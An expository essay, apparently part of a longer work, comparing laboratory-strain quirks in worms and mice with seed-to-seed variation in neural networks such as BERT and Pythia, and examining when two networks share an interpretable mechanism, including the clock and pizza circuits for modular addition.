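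Dougherty's other stock, which had survived under the name LSJ1, raised a problem because it fed in groups and had the social version of *npr-1*. If LSJ1 was N2's sibling, the solitary version must have arisen in the laboratory, and the twelve wild strains needed another explanation. Alternatively, somebody had mislabelled LSJ1, and it had never come from Bristol.

Weber and colleagues, including de Bono, decided between these explanations by sequencing LSJ1 (*Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication*, 2010). They found 3,246 apparent differences from the published N2 genome, of which 2,038 were probably errors in the published sequence. The remaining 1,208 were far too few for two unrelated wild strains. The team estimated from the known mutation rate that the two stocks had bred separately for about 18 years, which fits the laboratory records.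 LSJ1 was a true sibling of N2, so the solitary version of *npr-1* had arisen in captivity, and the twelve solitary strains were N2 or its descendants, which had got into other people's collections by accident.

The twelve strains were all the original specimen, although they had looked like independent confirmations from several collectors over three decades. Interpretability researchers should worry about making the same mistake. They could find a circuit in one open language model and then seem to confirm it in a dozen assistants that other developers had fine-tuned from that model.

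Besides feeding differently from LSJ1 worms, N2 worms laid 96% of their eggs within two days of the last larval stage, against 78% for LSJ1, and their embryos completed the later part of development in 309 minutes instead of 325. The review *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* lists body size and susceptibility to disease among the other traits that N2's laboratory mutations affect. Another review, *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, describes N2 as unlike any of more than 200 wild strains with published genomes. In *The laboratory domestication of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Sterken, Snoek and colleagues (2015) conclude that natural strains are better guides to the worm's behaviour and physiology.

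Weber and colleagues also wanted to know whether N2 had become solitary by chance or because laboratory life favoured it. They crossed N2 with a social strain from Hawaii, let the offspring mix for ten generations, then bred about a thousand separate lines for nine more in the usual way, moving one worm at a time to a fresh plate without choosing it. Without selection, about half the surviving lines should have ended up with each version of *npr-1*, but 841 of 978 had N2's. They thought that solitary worms might be easier to pick up. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains*, tested a related idea by raising worms in conditions that suppressed the difference in feeding behaviour. N2's version kept its whole advantage, so laboratory conditions probably favoured something else that the gene affects, with solitary behaviour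 as a side effect.

Some laboratory quirks arise more than once. Two other *C. elegans* strains that biologists had kept crowded for years each lost the normal response to a chemical signal of crowding, according to *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation*. A biologist who surveyed only crowded laboratory strains might have concluded that lacking this response was normal for the species. Similarly, a mechanism could have a recurrence rate of 100% because of some peculiarity of the training recipe, and researchers could discover this only by examining networks from other recipes, not by adding seeds.

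A single sibling is also of limited help. Comparing the worm strains N2 and LSJ1 showed where they differed, but not which strain had changed at each place. To find out, Weber and colleagues sequenced wild worms from Hawaii and Kenya and assumed that any version found in both was the original. By that test, about 60% of the changes had occurred in LSJ1 and 39% in N2. Sibling networks have no common ancestor to recover, so the equivalent question is which of two mechanisms the training recipe produces more often, and two networks that disagree aren't enough to answer it.

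### One mutation in thirty strains of mouse

Mouse geneticists often study a human disease gene by disabling it in mice and seeing what changes. They mostly do this in one inbred strain, often C57BL/6J, and hope that the effect carries over to people. An effect that carries over to people should presumably also carry over to other mouse strains. Sittig, Carbonetto and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Genetic background limits generalizability of genotype-phenotype relationships*.

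The study used two genes that earlier work had linked to human disease, *Cacna1c* and *Tcf7l2*. For each gene, researchers mated C57BL/6J males that had one working copy and one disabled copy with ordinary females from 30 inbred strains. On average, half of each litter inherits the disabled copy, so within each strain's litters, mice with the mutation can be compared with siblings without it.

The effects depended heavily on the mother's strain. BioWorld reported that the same mutation increased anxious behaviour in some strains and decreased it in others. Two laboratories that had each picked one strain could have worked carefully and still reached opposite conclusions about what the gene does. Abraham Palmer, the senior author, told BioWorld that the rest of an animal's genes filter the effect of any mutation. The design may understate how much strain matters, because all the pups got half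 their genes from C57BL/6J fathers and so were more alike than purebred animals from the 30 strains would have been.

Two genes cannot show how common such reversals are across the genome, but they do not seem to be isolated cases. A later team put a mutation in the autism-linked gene *CHD8* into 33 mouse strains and found that physical and behavioural traits varied widely between them, as described in The Transmitter's *CHD8 mutation in 33 mouse strains yields range of traits*. Sometimes an effect does not appear at all in the most popular strain. *Unlocking metabolic insights with mouse genetic diversity* describes several readily available strains that develop fatty liver disease on a suitable diet. One of them, bred from wild mice and fed a Western diet, had liver scarring comparable to that of human patients. Researchers had long believed that mice could not model a severe form of the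 disease, but most metabolic studies use only C57BL/6J.

Different strains have different genes, so they correspond to different training recipes, not different seeds. The mutation corresponds to an intervention, such as knocking out a head or fine-tuning on particular examples, and its effect depends on what else is in the network. Wang and colleagues' knockout of the main name movers did little harm to GPT-2 small because backup heads took over. In a network without backups, the same knockout might have removed most of the score gap. Each result would be correct for the network tested, but neither would be the general effect of removing name movers.

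### A finding that held up

Programmed cell death is one of the great successes of worm research, even though biologists worked it out in N2, with its quirks. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 body cells as it develops, and 131 of them die. In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that these deaths need two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*. When either gene fails, cells that would have died survive. Other researchers later found that *ced-3* resembles a family of human genes whose proteins take cells apart, and that the human gene *BCL2*, which protects cells from death, also prevents some of these deaths when inserted into worms.

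The cell-death finding was well supported within the strain. The same cells die in nearly every worm, so biologists could recognize a mutant by a single cell that should have died. To extend the finding to humans, they looked for the human genes and showed that one of them did the same job when moved into the worm, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance. Disposing of unwanted cells, unlike feeding alone on a plate of bacteria, is also a basic need for almost any animal, so evolution would tend to preserve the machinery.

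How far findings from a specimen generalize therefore depends on what biologists are studying. N2 is a good guide to how cells die but a poor one to how worms feed. Whether GPT-2 small is representative is likewise a separate question for each mechanism. Finding induction heads in many other models, for example, would not show that other findings from GPT-2 small generalize.

### Where networks are easier, and where they are harder

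Interpretability researchers have several advantages over biologists. They can save a network's weights throughout training, follow that one network from start to finish, and compare it with its siblings at exactly the same step. Witvliet and colleagues had to kill a worm to map its brain, so they could never see one animal at two ages. Interpretability researchers can also copy a network, alter one head in the copy, and know that nothing else is different. Sittig and colleagues had to compare different animals, and even littermates with nearly identical genes develop somewhat differently. Saved weights also don't change, while N2 worm stocks go on changing in laboratories that keep them growing, which *Conditional Changes in Brood Size and Speed of Development* examines.

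Above all, researchers with the training recipe and the money can train more networks whenever they like, whereas Weber and colleagues were lucky that someone had kept N2's sibling strain alive for half a century.

But matching parts between individuals is much easier in worms than in neural networks. Every neuron in the worm has a name, and Witvliet and colleagues could recognize each one in all eight animals from its position and shape, even where a fibre had grown around the wrong side of the brain. This let them work out that 43% of connections varied. The attention heads within a layer start out interchangeable apart from their random weights, so the fifth head in one network has no particular relation to the fifth head in another network trained the same way. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which parts correspond before they can measure how much of a circuit two networks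 share.

Worms may also be more uniform than we should expect networks to be. Natural selection has had a very long time to make worm development reliable, because a worm whose essential circuits failed to form would leave few offspring. Training recipes have not been through this kind of selection, so we shouldn't use the stability of the worm's core wiring to predict how similar sibling networks will be.

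## How differently do networks from one recipe behave?

It is easier to compare how sibling networks behave than to compare their parts, because researchers can give every network the same questions and check whether the answers agree. Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018. In pretraining, BERT learns to guess hidden words in a passage, rather than to continue a text as GPT-2 does. Researchers then usually add a small classifier on top and fine-tune the network for a particular task, so the result depends on two random seeds, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning.

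### One hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the released BERT weights 100 times, varying only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Because all 100 networks started from the same pretrained weights, they should be more alike than networks trained separately from scratch.

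The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him", while "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". On new examples from MNLI, the collection used for training, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made many of the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 networks got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

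McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. In MNLI, a sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, so a network can do well by looking for shared words and ignoring grammar. HANS includes pairs for which this rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. The table gives the networks' accuracy on five kinds of such pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

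| Kind of pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

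A researcher who had only one of these networks could have concluded that fine-tuned BERT never detects who did what to whom, or that it usually does. But all 100 networks failed on the passive sentences, so any one of them would have led to the right conclusion about the others.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work showing that some of the 100 networks use syntax, while the others treat a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The two groups also occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight settings where the training error is low. Networks in both basins do well on MNLI, and the fine-tuning seed determines which basin a network reaches.

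McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would have varied even more if pretraining had also differed each time. Testing that required training BERT again from scratch.

### Why equal test scores leave so much open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a general explanation of why networks from one recipe behave differently. In the paper's terms, a training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data. Performance on held-out data can't distinguish these networks, so details such as the random seed determine which one the pipeline returns.

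They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has no neural network in it. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate that difference, but not β and D separately. With invented numbers, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but in the model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

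D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the training data favor a shortcut, identically trained networks should all have the same defect. In underspecification, the data allow the shortcut without favoring it, so some networks will learn it and others won't. In the HANS results, the uniform failure on passives looks like the first case, and the wide range of scores on swapped subjects and objects looks like underspecification. Comparing networks trained the same way can therefore help show whether a fault comes from the recipe or the seed.

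"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes an experiment with 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The spread depended on the type of distortion, and was only 0.3 points when the brightness had been altered. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of accuracy on the distorted ones, so choosing the copy with the best standard score would not reliably have chosen the most robust one.

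Ten networks for detecting eye disease, fine-tuned with different seeds, showed the same pattern. They performed similarly on images from the camera types in their training data but differed more on images from a new type, which is what they would be given in a new clinic.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times. One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how closely each network's choices followed the share of women in various occupations. A network that follows these shares links "she" to a nurse more readily than to a mechanic. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and networks with the same pretraining tended to cluster together. HANS scores also depended on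 the pretraining seed, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that researchers should read results like these as "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms". A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, so they were recommending instance claims rather than recipe claims.

Some differences between siblings are noise, because a short test can make equally good networks score differently. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller BERT's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test, so most of the spread came from which questions were on the test. For the larger BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly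 all of the spread reflected real differences. Noise of this size cannot explain a range from 0% to 66% on swapped subjects and objects.

### The MultiBERTs

Thousands of papers reported on BERT's performance, but most of the published results came from a few released checkpoints. If one of those networks was unusual, conclusions drawn from it might not hold for others trained the same way. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact, the particular network a researcher tests, and the procedure, the training recipe that produced it.

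The MultiBERTs are 25 copies of the standard 12-layer BERT, each pretrained from different starting weights and with the data in a different order. All 25 are public, so other researchers can study the effect of the pretraining seed without repeating the training, which took about four and a half days per network on 16 of Google's specialized chips. For five of the networks, 28 checkpoints from during training are also public, 140 in total, so that others can study how the networks diverge.

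Sellam and colleagues compared the 25 networks with the original BERT on eight language tasks from a collection called GLUE and on SQuAD, in which a network finds the answer to a question in a passage. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25. But it scored higher than all of them at deciding whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, and lower than all of them on SQuAD.

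The mismatch may come from the training recipe. The original BERT was trained for one million steps. When Sellam and colleagues stopped there, their networks matched it on SQuAD but lagged on GLUE. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE but did better on SQuAD, and these are the versions the team released. The team also could not get the exact text Google had used, so they substituted a newer collection made in the same way. The 25 networks therefore share a recipe with one another but not, strictly, with the original. Since there is only one original, nobody can say how much of the mismatch is due to its seed and how much to its recipe.

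### A bias that depends on the pretraining run

Sellam and colleagues' main example also concerned pronouns and occupations. They used Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations, and measured bias as the correlation between a network's tendency to link an occupation with women and the share of women in that occupation. A correlation of zero would mean that the network's choices were unrelated to the employment statistics. They trained five small classifiers to resolve the pronouns on top of each pretrained network, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

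Accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining run (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A team with only one of these networks could therefore report that BERT barely reflects occupational stereotypes or that it reflects them strongly, depending on which network it had.

Some of this spread came from the small classifiers, so Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more on each of five pretrained networks. Four of the five looked fairly similar, but the one with seed 1 stood out, with an average correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for seed 0. A difference that large was unlikely to be due to chance in the classifiers or the test sentences.

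They then tried to reduce the bias by pretraining each of the 25 networks for another 50,000 steps on text with pronouns such as "he" and "she" randomly swapped. This worked for most seeds, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. But the average improvement, 0.16, is smaller than the difference between the untreated networks with seeds 0 and 1. If a researcher had treated seed 1 and compared it with an untreated seed 0, an average-sized improvement would have left the treated network looking more biased. Comparing each network with its own treated copy avoids this error.

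### The Multi-Bootstrap

Even with 25 networks, an average difference might be due to luck, either in the seeds or in the 60 occupations. Sellam and colleagues introduced a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that allows for both. An ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a result might change with new data by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. The Multi-Bootstrap draws from the networks and the test items at the same time:

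1. Draw pretraining seeds at random from those available, returning each one before the next draw, until there are as many as at the start. Some seeds will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw test items in the same way.
3. Score the drawn networks on the drawn items, with and without the treatment, and take the difference. If each pretrained network has several fine-tuned versions, average over them.
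4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times, and keep every difference.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The share of differences with the wrong sign is the p-value, which is small when luck is an unlikely explanation.

For a small example with invented numbers, suppose that there are three pretrained networks, A, B and C, and three test items. Each entry is the number of points by which a treatment changes the score, averaged over several fine-tunings:

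| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| Item 2 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Item 3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

The average change is +1. With only network A, we would have found a gain of 3 points, and with only C, a loss of 1. One round of the bootstrap might draw networks A, C and C and items 1, 3 and 3, for an average of −0.33. Another might draw A, A and B with items 1, 2 and 2, for an average of +3. There are only 729 equally likely draws, so we can compute them all instead of sampling. The treatment appears harmful in 168 of them, or 23%, and the middle 95% of the averages run from −1.7 to +3.7, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the treatment helps. If we resampled only the networks and treated the three items as fixed, the treatment would appear harmful in 15% of draws, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

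Sellam and colleagues found the same effect in their real data when they trained 25 more networks from scratch on the swapped text. These networks had an average bias of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the networks that had received swapped text only at the end. Resampling only seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would accept as firm evidence, and resampling only occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the experiment did not establish that starting from scratch reduces bias further. The new networks did not descend from the earlier ones and could not be paired with them, so the method drew seeds separately for each group.

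The method's mathematical guarantee holds when there are many networks and many test items, so it doesn't cover a study with three of each. The method also estimates only a recipe's average behaviour. With enough networks, a researcher could estimate the average bias very precisely while the bias of individual networks still ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, and anyone who uses a single network needs to know that range too.

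### Fifty Pythia runs

BERT is now an old design, and most current language models produce text one token at a time, as GPT-2 and Pythia do. The best public evidence on how seeds affect this kind of model comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who retrained Pythia networks at five sizes with new seeds. Counting the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run.

Most of what van der Wal and colleagues measured varied little between seeds. At a given size, the ten networks usually reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at about the same points in training. Larger networks did better than smaller ones regardless of seed. Information about grammar and meaning also developed on a similar schedule inside the networks, whatever the seed. The stability is less impressive on four of the eight tests, because networks of every size did no better than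 guessing on them.

Networks with similar total scores still gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared these answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two networks agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was about 0.7 after the first thousand steps and about 0.5 by the end of training. The researchers suspect the early figure was higher because the barely trained networks all began with the same wrong answer. Scores for gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, which they attribute more to unreliable bias tests than to real differences between the networks. That view is reasonable for their data, but it does not explain the MultiBERTs result, where the difference between seeds 0 and 1 held up over 25 classifiers each.

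Two of the 50 runs went wrong, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, 410 million weights. Their training error spiked partway through, and their accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, and found that the two runs departed from the others long before their scores dropped. However, they needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, which limited the statistics' use as an early warning.

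Someone who trained the largest size only once, with one of those two seeds, might have blamed the recipe for the poor result. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but two failures in ten are enough to make a single poor run weak evidence against a recipe.

### Later and larger models

In most of the later work, overall measures vary little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the effect of seeds on a 300-million-weight model, with five runs for each source of chance. The standard deviation of the final error was about 0.008 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, and only slightly less when only one did. Fixing one source of chance therefore removes little of the variation, as Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a single altered weight would suggest.

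In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-weight model's training on three different sets of text. The average score over ten tests stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, while the score on one test of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. This is a weak test of how much seeds matter, since the three versions shared the first nine-tenths of their training.

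*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight networks with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different seed. It reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the networks saw the data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, were fairly stable, and so was the networks' ability to predict Wikipedia text. The paper presents the variation as a weakness of pretraining at the scale that academic groups can afford. Results may vary less between larger training runs, but few people can afford to repeat one to check.

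*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether it helps to train a 3-billion-weight model on artificial tasks before it sees ordinary text, using three seeds with this extra stage and three without it. The effect went in the same direction with all three seeds for every category of practical task. But on BLiMP, a test of grammar, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, and the models trained without the extra stage differed by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported that the extra stage helps grammar or that it harms it.

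Fine-tuning is still unpredictable too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for large language models fine-tuned with five seeds per task. On RTE, a small test of the same kind as MNLI, the standard deviation was about four percentage points (a variance of 18). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges having compared fine-tuning recipes as if running the same one twice would give the same score. The variation between runs was in fact about twice as large as the ±3.4-point error that comes from having only 1,000 test questions.

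The networks in these sweeps are all far smaller than the leading commercial models. The largest are the ten 7-billion-weight networks in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), which have the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 and differ only in their starting weights. According to van der Wal and colleagues, these networks' checkpoints were still not public in 2025, so outsiders could not test them on anything new.

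This evidence supports the rule that a recipe's average performance on familiar tests varies little from seed to seed, while behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can vary a great deal. The first part of the rule holds more firmly for training error and for averages over many tests than for any single benchmark. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs does not always vary. For example, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' networks failed on passive sentences, and D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers hardly differed on brightened photographs. One network is therefore often enough to estimate a recipe's average performance, but it is weak evidence of how other networks from the recipe will handle unusual inputs, even if its average score is good.

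## When do two networks have the same mechanism?

To measure how often a mechanism recurs among siblings, researchers first need a rule for deciding which networks have it. The recurrence rate depends heavily on that rule. Two teams using different rules could examine the same twenty siblings, and one could report that all of them share a mechanism while the other reports that almost none do.

### Why "layer 5, head 1" means nothing in a sibling

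Researchers usually record a circuit as a list of heads, each with a layer number and a number within its layer. The layer number carries some information, because layer 5 works on what layer 4 has produced, but the number within the layer is arbitrary. All the heads in a layer read the same input and the layer adds up their outputs, so their order doesn't affect the total. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small could be arranged in 479,001,600 different orders without changing the model's predictions. Neurons in an MLP block can also be reordered, as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

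Swapping heads 1 and 2 in one layer of GPT-2 small would not change the network's response to any text, but a program that matched circuits by head number would report a changed mechanism. This problem arises in every layer when comparing siblings, because chance determines which of the layer's 12 heads learns a given function. Trott makes the same point about heads, except for a few unusual designs in which a head's position in its layer matters.

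### Five ways to correspond

Neurophysiologists face a similar difficulty. Nervous systems vary in their details from one animal to another, so researchers match cells by the genes they express, their function, the timing of their activity or the cells they connect to. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond:

- In *function*, when they do the same job. A head that copies a name from earlier in the sentence would match any other head that does so, wherever each one sits.
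- In *position*, when they sit in the same place. This can mean the same layer or the same relative depth. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 match only in relative depth.
- In *time of development*, when they form at the same stage of training. Trott cites studies in which several kinds of specialized circuit began to form after a network had seen roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.
- In *relation to other parts*, when they work with the same kinds of partner. An induction head depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer, so a researcher could look for the same pairing in another network.
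- In *configuration*, when they occupy the same region of weight space or produce the same geometric pattern in the network's activity. Some networks trained on arithmetic, for example, arrange the numbers in a circle.

Induction heads do well by this standard. Networks of various sizes have heads with this function, which form at similar times in training, work with the same kinds of components and tend to be at similar relative depths. Trott suggests this is because the function suits the training objective so well. Finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and checking what followed it is an obvious way to predict the next token.

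Trott considers function the minimum, and probably the only correspondence that two circuits strictly need to count as doing the same thing. He argues that the other four are still informative. For example, he found that one simple kind of head forms earlier in large Pythia models than in small ones, and a test of function alone would miss this difference. Agreement in several respects also makes it more likely that two circuits are alike.

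This is a reasonable reply, but function is hard to establish. Trott identified his heads by where they direct their attention, which he says is not enough to show what they contribute to the network's predictions. Two networks' functions can also match to different degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that only give the same outputs as a network from those that also match its intermediate steps. Two networks can likewise give the same answer every time but reach it by different steps.

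### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition illustrates this well because a tiny network can learn it perfectly and researchers can write the candidate mechanisms as formulas. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart small transformers trained on this task and found that they worked much like a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, set out the method for a modulus of 59:

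1. The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, at the angle *wa*. Here *w* is 2π*k*/59, and the whole number *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs by multiplying their coordinates, using the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and a matching one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

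The multiplication in step 2 is easy for a transformer because attention multiplies one quantity by another. To see what happens when attention can't do this, Zhong and colleagues trained a similar network whose attention was fixed at the same value everywhere. It also learned the task perfectly and put the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

A clock face shows why averaging works. The pairs 6 and 7, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 o'clock. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one straight line through the centre, which runs from between 12 and 1 to between 6 and 7. Every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

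This method works less well when the two inputs are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a clock of radius 1, the midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, while the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 away. The midpoint of exact opposites is the centre itself, so 1 and 7 give the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores is the clock's formula multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got all of them right.

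Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to sort networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first input and in the second. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so the responses should match. They matched almost perfectly in the pizza network (99%) but not in the clock network (33%). *Distance irrelevance* is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs of inputs with the same difference, divided by the spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

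Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various strengths between fixed and normal. Among the networks that used circles, the mechanism switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly as attention got stronger, and the switch came at a higher strength in wider networks. Attention strength is part of the training recipe, so most of these networks were not trained the same way, and the results do not show how often a mechanism recurs under any one recipe. They do show that two networks with perfect scores can differ in a way that a researcher could describe precisely or overlook.

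### How finely to describe a mechanism

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first clue are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

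The theorem needs a modulus that splits into suitable factors, as 91 splits into 7 and 13, and a prime such as 59 does not split. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron follows a wave of a particular frequency and switches on for numbers that are close together when counted in steps of a certain size. These numbers include the answer but also many wrong candidates. Neurons with different frequencies switch on for different groups, and the right answer gets the highest score when their contributions are added.

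They tested this on transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers, across many moduli. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves of the predicted form, the networks mostly kept their accuracy. The exception was the later layers of transformers, where the fit also needed terms that combine the two inputs. The number of frequencies that networks learned grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

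The two papers agree on most of the facts. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute their signals very differently, but they dispute that this makes them different algorithms. The table shows how the answer changes as the description becomes more detailed.

| Description of the mechanism | A clock and a pizza | Two clocks that use different circles |
|---|---|---|
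| Gives the right remainder | Same | Same |
| Combines several waves, each of which narrows down the answer | Same | Same |
| Adds angles by multiplying coordinates | Different | Same |
| Uses circles with particular spacings | May differ | Different |

A coarse description always fits at least as many networks as a finer one that builds on it, but it predicts less. If we know only that a network combines waves, we cannot predict that its output will be least confident when its two inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle. We need the pizza description for that. Anyone worried about rare errors would need the finer description, even though it fits fewer networks.

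Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the researcher must choose how to measure precision, and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more exact one. At maximum precision, an account would include a lot of noise, and no two sibling networks would share a mechanism, since no two have the same weights.

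Zhong and colleagues' results also show how a loose standard can mislead. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who tested only the clock formula and accepted 75% as a good fit would have classified this network as a clock.

### When the method varies and the network does not

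Two analyses can disagree even when the networks do not differ in any relevant way. McCracken and colleagues describe two conflicting analyses of networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. One team reported that these networks used a generalized version of the clock. Another team analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the permutations into groups. If the second team was right, the first had misread its networks, and anyone who trusted both reports would have concluded that the networks differed when they did not.

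Automated methods introduce a less obvious kind of disagreement. A typical program scores every connection in a network for its importance to a task, averages the scores over a set of prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that these averages are estimates, which vary with the prompts the researcher happens to draw and with the altered prompts used for comparison. The circuit also depends on the settings of the selection rule, such as how many connections to keep. It therefore reflects the procedure as well as the network, yet researchers seldom report how uncertain it is.

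A cut-off can turn a tiny change in the scores into a visible change in the circuit. If the program keeps the top 100 connections, and the 100th and 101st have almost the same score, another sample of prompts may reverse their order. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP-IG, a widely used program of this type, changed markedly when they only paraphrased the prompts.

This sort of error distorts a recurrence rate predictably. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of detecting the mechanism in a network that has it is *d*, and the chance of reporting it in a network that lacks it is *f*, a study will report the mechanism in an average share *rd* + (1 − *r*)*f* of networks. When *d* is 80% and *f* is 10%, a study will report a mechanism that every sibling has in only about 80% of them, and readers may conclude that one training run in five produces a different mechanism. If half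 the siblings have it, the study will report it in about 45%. A researcher who knows *d* and *f* can estimate *r* by subtracting *f* from the reported share and dividing by *d* − *f*, but few studies measure either number.

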